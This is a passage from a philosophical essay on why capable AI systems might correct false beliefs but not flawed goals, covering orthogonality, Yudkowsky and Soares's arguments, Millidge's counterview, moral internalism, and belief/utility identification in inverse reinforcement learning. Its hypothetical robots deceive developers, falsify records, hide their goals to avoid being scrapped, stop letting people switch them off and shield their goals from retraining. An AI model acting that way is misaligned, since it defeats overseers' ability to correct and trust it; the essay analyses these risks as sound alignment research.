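An obvious objection is that the training method, not reality, adjusts a neural network, and it corrects whatever lowers the score. If half of the training examples test a network's predictions and the other half test how it treats people, then treating people badly will lower its score as much as predicting badly. The squirrel developers could train their robots on the mainland too, where the second robot would score worse than the first. On this view, premise 3 describes careless training, and the asymmetry comes from the training method, not from anything about beliefs and goals.

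This objection also casts doubt on the last part of premise 4. Feedback can become more detailed as a learner improves. Once a robot has learned not to trample squirrels, developers may penalise it for frightening them, and later for making them too tame to avoid foxes. Developers can therefore teach a system that has learned part of the intended goal more of the rest.

Defenders of the argument can reply that premise 3 holds even when the tests are harder. Training on the mainland would correct the second robot, but the sand-counter would do well there too, and on any other test that it recognised as a test. The third robot would behave well until it had a chance to falsify the records, and falsifying them would then raise its score. Yudkowsky stresses that people can't reliably score whether a system does what they want, because a system can also get a high score by deceiving them or taking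 control of the scoring. Human judges also make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns to please them perfectly will learn those mistakes. An engineer's beliefs about a bridge face a different kind of test, because whether the bridge stands doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

But people decide how to score many beliefs, too. A network trained to predict what people write scores better if it predicts their common mistakes. It may still represent them as mistakes, but its score doesn't simply measure whether what it writes is true. Premise 2 therefore also depends on the training method.

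Critics can also ask why we should expect training to produce a sand-counter, since it rewarded looking after squirrels and a secret wish to count sand adds nothing to the score. Premise 3 implies that the robots get the same score, but not that they are equally likely. A girl who loves history and one who wants to please her parents may get the same exam mark, but we don't usually worry that a student with that mark secretly plans to count sand. Which goal a system acquires may depend on its initial network, the order in which it learned things, and which goals are easiest for it to represent.

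This is a good reply to anyone who infers from premise 3 that the intended goal is unlikely, but it doesn't give developers a way to get that goal. Yudkowsky says that developers can score a network's outward behaviour, but that nobody has a general method for putting particular properties inside it or checking that they are there. If he is right, developers who get the intended goal will do so partly through luck or through features of training that they don't fully understand.

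Those features do seem to matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effect of a similar method faded in tests less like the training. But in other work, OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on 44 evaluations outside that training.

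Other people can also give an agent a reason to change. If a robot openly prefers sand to squirrels, someone may scrap it, so in that sense reality can penalize goals as well as beliefs. But the robot can also avoid being scrapped by hiding what it wants, so this pressure may correct its behaviour without changing its final goal.

### Does a goal fail to carry over if the system never had it?

Critics also object to the idea that a loss function should state the goal developers want a system to have. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, but uses the treat to change what the dog is disposed to do. Similarly, a loss function may work well for changing a network even if minimising the loss would be a terrible goal for the network to have. These critics think we should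 ask what each kind of training makes a system care about.

This bears on Carry-over because the second robot's goal carries over fully from the island to the mainland. It cared about squirrels in general on the island, and it still does when it protects grey squirrels on the mainland. It never had a special concern for red squirrels that could fail to carry over.

The first robot's goal should carry over just as well. If it wants red squirrels to thrive, it has a reason to keep that goal, since red squirrels would probably do worse if it came to want something else. It may even try to influence its later training so that its goal survives. Premise 6 is therefore compatible with good goals lasting. It supports the claim that a capable agent will tend to get rid of its false beliefs but not the flaws in its goals.

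Soares predicts a worse outcome, that a system's good behaviour will break down as the system becomes more capable. This is plausible if the good behaviour was only a habit that gets in the way of the system's final goal. A robot that lets people switch it off out of habit may stop letting them once it sees how this affects the squirrels. The prediction is less plausible if the system wants to behave well for its own sake.

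### What natural selection did to human goals

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the example of evolution. For a very long time, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes. It produced brains that got people to the Moon, but it didn't make people want above all to pass on their genes. They wanted food and sex, and once they had contraception, many used it to have sex without having children. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they don't try to stop enjoying good meals and eat only to pass on their genes. This fits premise 6 very well.

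Evolution is only one example, and it differs from AI training in important ways. Genes can't contain a list of a person's values. They build a brain, which then learns from pleasure, pain and much else over a lifetime. Some critics think this learning is a better model for AI training than evolution is, and we have billions of examples of it. People come to care about friends, strangers and works of art, not just whatever rewarded them. This is further evidence that a goal can differ from the reward that produced it, but it also suggests that rewards can produce goals we are glad to have.

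Our ancestors also had no concept of passing on genes, so natural selection could hardly have given them that goal. But AI systems can learn a great deal about what people value from their training text, so developers may be able to give them a goal based on a concept they already have.

We could also deny that evolution failed. Most people still want to eat, stay healthy, gain the respect of others and raise children. If natural selection could not have made our ancestors want more than that, it did fairly well. Natural selection has no goals of its own, so whether we call the result a success depends on which goal we attribute to it.

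### Judging outcomes and achieving them

Beren Millidge rejects Carry-over and defends almost the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks that judging whether an outcome is good is generally easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of what people value should extend further than its ability to act. He offers several reasons:

- Developers often use a "reward model", which predicts how people would rate an output, to score a system during training. It can be a small addition to a much larger network and still work well.
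- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.
- A system that doesn't know whether people would approve of something can treat it as bad and leave it alone. Caution of this kind is much less helpful when the system has to work out how to achieve something difficult.

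Most of this evidence concerns what a system *knows* about human values, which is part of its world model. A con artist may understand exactly what his victim wants, and the sand-counting robot has to understand what its developers want in order to fool them. Soares had already written that he wouldn't take good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way about how hard it is to control a system's goals. Millidge's cautious system will avoid what people might dislike only if it already cares about what they dislike.

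But Millidge also says it is trivial to direct an agent toward a particular utility function if the agent plans with an explicit model. If developers could use the system's own understanding of human values as its goal, the goal would improve along with the world model. For example, a robot whose goal was to do what its developers would approve of could learn that they preferred red squirrels, and protect the squirrels for that reason. Premise 4 would be false of this robot, because skill at understanding people *would* help correct its goal.

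Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to give values to systems that also act on learned habits without planning. He also warns that a system may find outcomes that its reward model rates too highly, especially if it searches hard for them and is much more powerful than the reward model. If the robot's reward model mistakes plastic squirrels for real ones, the robot may fill the woods with plastic squirrels. The design therefore reduces the asymmetry only if the system treats the reward model as fallible evidence of what people value.

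### When nobody is there to score

Part of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how independently AI systems will learn. People who supervise a system closely can tell it what they want whenever it discovers something new, and can correct its goals as well as its beliefs, though only where they notice a problem. Premise 6 matters less for such a system, because it doesn't have to correct its goals by itself.

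Humans went from stone tools to antibiotics without an outside supervisor. They came up with ideas, kept the ones that seemed to work, and built on them. An AI system that learned this way would face situations very different from its training, partly because its own discoveries would create them. Failed experiments would continue to correct its beliefs even if its developers were no longer supervising it.

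It would face questions about its goals whose answers nobody had scored. Suppose the squirrel robot learns genetic engineering and finds that it can give grey squirrels red fur. Would these be the red squirrels it was supposed to protect? A biologist could tell it which species they belong to, but that wouldn't settle what it should care about. The developers may never have considered the question, and they might disagree about the answer.

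An optimist can point out that people have clear preferences about many things that nobody yet knows how to do. For example, I oppose making a new plague, even though I don't know how to make one. If a system shared such broad preferences, they could guide it in situations far from those in its training. A pessimist will doubt that the system shares them in a form that would survive large changes in its concepts and options.

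We face a similar uncertainty about our descendants. Nobody knows what people will want in two hundred years, yet most of us are willing to leave the future to them. That may be reasonable because they will start life with drives much like ours. Developers could try to give AI systems similar drives and then accept whatever goals the systems reached by learning and reflection. But the developers would first have to get those drives right, and a system that learned without supervision would have no general reason to correct mistakes in them.

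## Whether the nature of belief explains the asymmetry

An account of what a belief is, or of when it is defective, need not explain why a more capable agent would have fewer false beliefs. So even if beliefs aim at truth and goals don't, that may not explain why failed experiments would correct the squirrel robot's beliefs but not its final goal.

### Does the aim of belief make beliefs accurate?

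In 2000, Velleman argued that a state is a belief only if something regulates it for truth. Suppose the robot has recorded that squirrels eat seaweed, and nothing it sees ever changes that record. On Velleman's account the record isn't a belief, but the squirrels will still starve if the robot feeds them only seaweed. The account doesn't show that the robot's records are regulated for truth, just as the woman in the lifeguard's chair may be unable to swim even if only people who can swim count as lifeguards.

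If a state can count as a belief while responding only a little to evidence, a system can have beliefs and be wrong about most things. A stricter definition, which requires beliefs to respond a lot, would make every believer fairly accurate. But it doesn't help, because we could no longer assume that a particular system has beliefs.

The view that truth is the believer's own purpose looks more promising. Capable agents are good at achieving their purposes, so if all believers are trying to get things right, the more capable ones should succeed more often. But Steglich-Petersen, who defends a version of this view, says that people aim at truth only on particular questions, such as who broke a window. Which questions a capable agent will try to answer depends on what else it wants. The robot, for example, looks into what squirrels eat because it wants to keep them alive.

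A norm of truth applies to a false belief for as long as the belief lasts, but does nothing by itself to end it, just as a speed limit doesn't slow a car down unless the driver respects it or fears a fine. Fear seems to have a standard much like belief's. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, suggests that a fear is correct if and only if the thing feared is dangerous, and that we can't reason our way into fear from considerations unrelated to danger. Yet many people are terrified of moths they know to be harmless and feel calm in cars, which are more dangerous.

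On the historical account, natural selection favoured mechanisms that produced true beliefs. This history explains why animals now have mostly true beliefs, and it also makes truth the function of those mechanisms. The function is therefore not a further cause of the accuracy. Similarly, training may explain both why a runner is fast and why she has a medal, but the medal doesn't make her fast. Davidson's Swampman has no functions of this kind, but he would find his way to Davidson's house as easily as Davidson did.

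Because an accurate world model helps with almost any goal, the instrumental explanation predicts that agents will have accurate beliefs, but only where accuracy is useful to them. If belief itself somehow drew agents towards the truth, a capable agent should be as reliable about the kings of Assyria as about squirrel food. On the instrumental explanation, it will be reliable about the kings only if its goals depend on knowing about them, or if skills it learned for other purposes make the answer easy to find.

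Bostrom also points out that an agent might have a final goal that involves being ignorant of certain facts. Greater capability would then make it better at staying ignorant. We should expect this if agents use their abilities to get what they want, but it would be very strange if capability improved beliefs because of what beliefs are.

### Could a final goal be mistaken?

Even if every belief aims at truth, it doesn't follow that final goals have no aim of their own. Chess has rules, but that doesn't show that poker has none. We need a separate argument to show that nothing corrects final goals.

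Hume gave the best-known explanation of the asymmetry between beliefs and goals. He noticed that writers on morality move from saying what *is* so to saying what *ought* to be so without explaining the step. I can see that it is sunny, but I can't conclude from this that I ought to go outside unless I already think something like "sunshine is good for me".

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, applies this to an agent that wants only to make paperclips. The agent needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips would exist if it took a certain action. It could answer all of them correctly without considering whether paperclips are worth having. It could even dismantle a person for raw materials without disagreeing with us about the value of human life, because it would have no view on the subject.

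Anscombe's account of wanting is less permissive. She holds that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good" (quoted in Bond, 2009, *On Desiring the Desirable*). He may be wrong that the thing has this good feature, but the feature must really be one of the forms of good. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say anything in its favour, Anscombe would doubt that he wants it.

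If she is right, a machine that sees nothing good in counting sand doesn't want to count it. But it may keep counting, and we would need another word for whatever makes it do so, just as Velleman needed another word for the conviction of the man who thinks he is Napoleon. A standard for goals, like a standard for beliefs, changes agents only if something makes them conform to it.

### What capability requires of goals

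Capability puts some limits on final goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis but says it is false if taken literally. Bostrom had admitted that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such a mind could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes from the thesis goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient.

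He also excludes goals that are too complicated. An agent that needed twenty years to check what it wanted before each decision wouldn't achieve much. Bostrom makes a related point about simple minds. Motives may not belong to an agent unless they are connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power.

Some goals are impossible to achieve. Arbital gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong thinks an agent could still *have* a goal like this, but no amount of intelligence would help it succeed.

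A capable agent also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Suppose a robot would rather have a red squirrel than a grey one, a grey one than a black one, and a black one than a red one. It would pay a little for each swap, so a dealer could repeat the same three swaps until the robot had no money left. But the robot can avoid this by ranking the three colours in any order.

An agent sometimes has a reason to replace its final goal. Bostrom imagines agents that can inspect one another's goals. Others may refuse to deal with an agent they don't trust, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check the change. This would push agents towards goals we recognise as decent, but only where others can inspect those goals. The agent would make the change because doing so serves its old goal, not because it has discovered that the old goal was mistaken.

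An agent could meet all these requirements, and have accurate beliefs about beaches and counting machines, and still want to count sand.

### From knowing what is right to caring about it

If there are moral truths, an accurate world model might have to include them, and then accurate beliefs could lead to good goals. The argument goes like this:

1. There are moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
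2. A sufficiently capable agent would know them.
3. Anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a sufficiently capable agent would be motivated to act morally.

Olle Häggström set out an argument of this kind in 2018, according to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Its third premise is a strong form of "moral internalism". In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may accept both.

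People who accept the second premise think it would be odd if an agent could reason well about everything except what is worth doing, since it can't see or touch mathematics either and would still have to learn it. They think a good enough reasoner in the position of Parfit's man would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and likewise that paperclips aren't worth filling the world with. We can easily imagine a brilliant agent that never realises this, just as we can easily imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but we don't expect general reasoning ability to lead someone to reject evolution.

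The comparison between moral and mathematical knowledge is weaker than it looks, because mistakes in mathematics have practical consequences, such as collapsed bridges. A sand-counter that has to deal with people needs to know what they *think* is right so that it can predict what they will do, but it gains nothing from knowing what is actually right. The instrumental explanation therefore gives us no reason to expect it to have moral knowledge. Skill at reasoning might still lead it to that knowledge, but reasoning often works by removing contradictions, and Parfit's man doesn't seem to contradict himself.

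Dung grants that a superintelligence that knew the moral truths might write the best ethics papers in the world, but argues that it still might not care about those truths. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that it could ask itself whether its goals were sensible, as people can. Dung replies that an agent may be able to reconsider a goal but have no motive to change it, just as the robot that wanted red squirrels to thrive had a reason to keep that goal. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

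But people do change their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is hard to believe, since it would make a parent's love for a child a means to something else. Bostrom replies more plausibly that people who decide to have a child often expect to come to value the child for its own sake, though they don't yet. They may decide this because of something they already value, such as becoming a person who cares about someone else. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have no such value to motivate a change.

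The third premise was supposed to avoid this difficulty by connecting moral judgement directly to motivation. Dung accepts it for the sake of argument but says it still doesn't help. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice without feeling any inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a man could exist, but they say he isn't sincerely judging that he ought to do anything, and that when he calls something "wrong" he may mean only that other people call it wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement.

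The argument works only if "knowing" what is right means the same thing throughout. If knowing includes being moved, an agent could have a superb world model and predict every word people say about morality, yet not know what is right. The agent's skill at prediction would then not be enough to support the second premise. If knowing doesn't include being moved, the professor knows what is right and the third premise is false of him. Either way, we need a further fact about what the agent cares about.

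Many internalists defend the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, unless a stronger motive gets in the way. A superintelligence might have stronger motives, and it might not be psychologically normal or rational in the required sense. Bostrom says an agent could be faultless at choosing means to its ends yet lack some other faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully.

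The argument could still work if an agent unmoved by moral truths had to be worse at other things. Arbital gives the example of aliens offering us a million dollars for each paperclip. We would have no special difficulty planning how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might plan less well than we would if it had to avoid noticing that paperclips were pointless, and this damaged the rest of its thinking. But if it can notice that *we* find paperclips pointless without minding, it has nothing to avoid.

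### Could a predictor serve any goal?

Armstrong leaves moral realism aside, because experiments can't currently settle it, and asks instead what kinds of agent could exist. One of his arguments uses an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world:

1. Suppose that people can build an Oracle.
2. They connect it to an agent of ordinary human intelligence that wants to make paperclips.
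3. The agent asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips.
4. Together, the two make up a superintelligent system that pursues paperclips.

The same construction works for other goals. So anyone who thinks a superintelligence couldn't pursue paperclips has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or at least not one that would cooperate. An opponent can't just reply that the Oracle would know that making so many paperclips was wrong and would refuse to answer. That assumes that skill at prediction brings moral motives with it, which is what the opponent was trying to prove.

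Armstrong also doubts that all superintelligences would end up with similar goals. For that to happen, every designer who foresaw the convergence and didn't want it would have to fail to prevent it, despite doing everything they could. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But he accepts that his arguments don't prove people could build an agent with any given goal. He finds it more plausible that some goals are impossible to give an agent than that all agents converge on a few.

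None of this shows which goals are likely. Dung discusses a suggestion by Peter Railton, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, capable systems would normally acquire both. Dung thinks that a critic of orthogonality should try to show that an agent must have certain goals to learn certain abilities. Experience with simpler systems suggests otherwise, since developers have trained them to excel at maximising all sorts of rewards, including meaningless ones. But Dung leaves open whether this will also be true of the wide range of complex abilities a superintelligence would need.

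### Knowledge and values that develop together

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values can't be separated so easily. In living things they evolved together, because both helped organisms to maintain themselves. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both unpleasant and a kind of prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most of the rest.

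Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to determine what is relevant. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than chess. An agent that tried to work out how each of them would affect the number of paperclips would never start making paperclips. Philosophers call this the frame problem.

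Large language models, which learn to predict human writing, avoid the problem by considering only plausible next steps. Heylighen argues that because people's values affect what they write, the models learn those values along with the facts. If asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, such a model would never suggest using human flesh, except perhaps because its training data included Bostrom's example.

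But the chess example also counts against this argument. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every sequence of moves, and their sense of what is relevant serves only the goal of winning. A paperclip-maker would need a similar sense of what matters for making paperclips, such as wire, electricity and the police. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts depend heavily on the problem and don't easily carry over to others. That may make a paperclip-maker hard to build. But agents with very different final goals need many of the same things, so a sense of relevance acquired pursuing one goal could be useful for many others.

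Even among animals, knowledge and values can develop together without leading to the same goals. A bat's hearing evolved along with its appetite for moths, and some moths can hear bats and tend to flee from them. The two animals have opposite goals despite their shared evolutionary history and environment.

The argument may also not extend far beyond living organisms. Heylighen says that AI systems don't have to maintain themselves as organisms do, and so have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. The evolutionary reason for connecting knowledge with values doesn't apply to them, so the connection has to come from their training. Human writing contains the schemes of poisoners and fraudsters as well as the views of people who condemn them, and a model has to understand both to predict it well. Heylighen accepts that developers have to teach models to refuse requests for things like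 bomb-making instructions. Developers would have much less to teach if good values came with the knowledge.

The argument gives us a reason to expect that a model trained on human writing will start out with preferences closer to ours than to a sand-counter's. But those preferences would come from what people happened to write, and developers usually then train the model with rewards. If those rewards favor something else, they might change what the model pursues and leave most of its knowledge intact.

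## Whether an agent's beliefs and goals can be told apart

If rewards can change what a model pursues without changing what it knows, its goals and knowledge must be separate. The belief-goal asymmetry assumes they are. But we usually infer what agents believe and want from their actions, which depend on both.

### The same choices from different beliefs

When an agent maximises expected utility, only the products of probability and utility affect its choices, so a higher utility can make up for a lower probability.

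Suppose Ada has a market stall and thinks sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow. She can sell ice cream, sell umbrellas or stay at home. Bea has the same options but thinks the chance of sun is 0.9. She also has a leaking roof, so what happens on a rainy day matters much more to her:

| | Ada: sun (0.5) | Ada: rain (0.5) | Ada's expected utility | Bea: sun (0.9) | Bea: rain (0.1) | Bea's expected utility |
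|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Umbrellas | 18 | 60 | 39 | 10 | 300 | 39 |
| Stay at home | 36 | 36 | 36 | 20 | 180 | 36 |

Both women will sell ice cream, and they would also agree about any other option we could add. To get Bea's utilities, we multiply Ada's by 0.5/0.9 for sun and by 0.5/0.1 for rain. When we then multiply by Bea's probabilities, we get back exactly the products we had for Ada. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general rule, which works for any new probabilities as long as none of them is zero:

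> new utility = old utility × (old probability ÷ new probability)

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens. We could then offer Ada a choice between a prize if it is sunny and the same prize if it rains. She doesn't mind which she gets, so we would correctly conclude that she thinks sun and rain are equally likely. Bea doesn't mind either, but we would be wrong to conclude the same about her.

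Inferring people's beliefs from the bets they accept can produce large errors if money is worth more to them in one outcome than in another. Tsakas describes a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would mean she thought his chance of recovering was 90%. But money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. The example goes back to letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective expected utility theory. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he would live with it until something better came along.

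Some theorists reply that it doesn't matter which description we use, since all the descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas answers that we often have other reasons for wanting to know what somebody believes. For example, the husband's employer may want the wife's honest opinion before renewing his contract.

### What new evidence does

Suppose Ada and Bea both hear a forecast of rain, and they agree that the forecaster is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. Ada now thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, while Bea thinks it is about 0.31. Their expected utilities are:

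| | Ada | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 26 | 50 |
| Umbrellas | 51.6 | 99.2 |
| Stay at home | 36 | 69.2 |

Both switch to umbrellas. Bea's numbers are all about 1.92 times Ada's, so they still rank every option the same way. Their rankings will always match if they agree about how likely the evidence would be in each kind of weather. The evidence then multiplies both women's products for each kind of weather by the same amount, and turning the results back into probabilities only rescales all of a woman's options by the same factor.

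Evidence can correct a belief even when it doesn't show in anyone's choices. If five independent forecasters of this kind all predict rain, Ada will think the chance of rain is 99.9% and Bea 99.1%. Their beliefs will have almost converged, although somebody watching the stalls would never have seen them act differently. But no forecast will change the fact that Bea cares more about rainy days than Ada does.

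In practice, it would be hard for Bea to maintain her combination of beliefs and utilities if her belief about the weather were wrong. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, from an online forum, considers a founder who would rather believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than a 10% chance of making $9 billion. The expected profit is the same, but changing one probability in a limited world model changes others too, and we know of no better way to reach the right combination than getting each part right separately. If Bea also used her forecast to decide whether to water a neighbour's garden, she would need to distort her concern for the garden as well.

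### Scoring the predictions themselves

If developers trained Ada and Bea by scoring only what their stalls earned, the two would always get the same score. Training would not favor Ada's beliefs, even if she was right that half of all days are sunny. Reality therefore does not always correct a false belief, because a compensating error in the agent's utilities can hide it.

Developers can break the tie by scoring the forecasts directly. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. One such rule gives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and what happens, counting sun as 1 and rain as 0. If the true chance of sun is *p* and the forecast is *r*, the average penalty is:

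> *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty is smallest when *r* equals *p*. If half of all days are sunny, Ada's average penalty is 0.25 and Bea's is 0.41.

But a proper scoring rule may fail if we use it to decide how much to pay someone, because the payment is a bet, and bets can't separate beliefs from utilities. If Bea loses money in proportion to her penalty, she will report a 0.5 chance of rain. She thinks sun is nine times as likely as rain, but money matters nine times as much to her when it rains, so the two cancel out. Tsakas shows that the wife would likewise report a 90% chance of recovery while believing the chance is 10%.

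Tsakas's solution is to find something else the wife can bet on. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which half of the patients get a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets about the treatment reveal her beliefs. If she thinks his chance of recovering is 30% with the drug and 10% without it, she will bet as if the chance that he had the placebo is 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. No other pair of recovery chances fits both numbers. We have to assume that she has no stake in the treatment itself, and *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that ordinary choices can't reveal whether this is true.

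Training a network on a predictive loss differs from paying it, because gradient descent changes the network's forecasts whether or not the network values a good score. It would move Bea's forecast towards 0.5 even if she cared only about her roof. Developers use a similar score to train language models to predict text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and a model gets the best average score when its probabilities match those of human writing.

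In this precise sense, training can single out beliefs, at least if the agent acts on the forecasts it reports. But correcting Bea's forecast would not correct her utilities. With a forecast of 0.5 and the same utilities, she would expect a utility of 50 from ice cream and 155 from umbrellas, so she would sell umbrellas instead.

We can't learn how much a rainy day *should* matter to Bea by observing the weather. To score her final goals, developers would have to supply a standard themselves, and they could easily score the wrong thing. Scoring a system's answers about which of two outcomes people prefer tests its beliefs about people, while scoring its actions tests its beliefs and goals together.

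### Goals and imperfect agents

If we already know what a rational agent believes, we can infer much more about its goals from its choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists infer goals from behaviour, often by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. Researchers have also done the reverse, inferring what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that each player wants to win the game.

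Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because behaviour contains too little information to separate beliefs from goals. In a world with 20 states and five actions, recording how often an agent takes each action in each state gives us 80 independent numbers, but specifying its world model alone takes 1,900. Even if we know the agent's beliefs, several reward functions can fit what it does. For example, a robot might get a bonus whenever it reaches its charger and lose a larger amount when it leaves, just enough to offset the delay. It would behave as if there were no bonus. According to Rawat and Rust, watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards, apart from a constant.

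That works only if we know how the agent turns its goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where we don't know this. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

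Suppose a man loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday. He may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or want nothing and move the pieces out of habit. We can't rule out any of these explanations by watching more games, since each can fit everything he would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. One of the simplest is that the man wants to do exactly what he does and is perfectly rational. A sensible explanation is more complicated, because it has to specify how much he wants to win and which mistakes he tends to make. The opposite explanation, in which he wants to lose and always chooses the worst way to do so, is about as simple as the sensible one.

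The result is consistent with people having goals that we can know. It shows that to identify those goals we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about each other's goals because they share such assumptions.

Later work has examined when this problem matters and how to reduce it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that which reward function we infer may not matter if we only want to imitate an agent, but matters a great deal if we want to understand the agent's motives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks where we already know the rewards. If we had seen the father play in tournaments he was certainly trying to win, we would know how well he can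 play. But this helps only if he plays the same way at home when he wants the same thing.

### Testing the separation in language models

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including which patients to test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as a degree of belief, was enough to predict most of the answers. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of that predictive power.

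Some of the questions also specified how likely the disease had to be before the model should order a test, or how bad each kind of mistake was. Judged by the probabilities it stated, the strongest model came closest to following these instructions. This is some evidence that it acts on those probabilities, because a model like Bea could follow the instructions only if its hidden preferences happened to cancel out its false reports. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

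Other results suggest that beliefs and goals are harder to tell apart. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of an illness and then for a diagnosis, which the models could defer. They worked out which weights on each kind of mistake would best explain a model's decisions. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, these weights fitted about 75% of its decisions, while the weights it claimed to use fitted only 58%. When given the probability of the illness, models also became less willing to defer, as if their preferences had changed along with their information.

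*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allowed for any utilities, so a model with Bea's preferences could have passed its tests. It still found that models often made decisions using information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

### Goals written as probabilities

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two parallel mathematical descriptions of an agent. In both, the agent has a world model and updates its beliefs when it observes something. One adds a utility function. The other, from a neuroscience theory called active inference, adds a *goal distribution*, which gives a high probability to what the agent would like to observe.

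Suppose an animal's goal distribution gives 0.8 to being warm and 0.2 to being cold. The "surprise" of an observation is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under this distribution, so being warm has a surprise of 0.32 and being cold 2.32. If the animal predicts a 90% chance of being warm in its den and a 30% chance outside, its expected surprise is 0.52 in the den and 1.72 outside. It therefore goes to its den.

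We can translate this into the language of utility by setting:

> utility of an observation = log(its probability in the goal distribution)

Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising expected utility. Levine points out that we can write any bounded utility function over observations this way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices.

Goals and beliefs now have the same mathematical form, but the agent still treats them differently. If the animal is cold all week, it should raise its estimate of how likely it is to be cold tomorrow, but it should not change its goal distribution to match, because it would then want to be cold and stop going to its den. This is the familiar difference in direction of fit between belief and desire.

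Goals can be represented as probabilities, just as beliefs can, so the asymmetry between them doesn't depend on their mathematical form. Developers could train a goal distribution towards a target with the same mathematics they use to train predictions. But human writing supplies the target for a language model's predictions, whereas somebody has to choose the target for a goal. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) says that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the goal distribution.

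What the distribution covers also matters. In Levine's version it covers the agent's observations, which would suit the squirrel robot that cares only about the records. To make a robot care about the squirrels themselves, its designers would need to define its goal over the state of the world.

Active inference also gives the agent credit for observations it expects to be informative. Such an agent may seek knowledge that has no use under its goal distribution, perhaps even knowledge about the kings of Assyria. A utility maximiser would do this only if its utility function rewarded knowledge.

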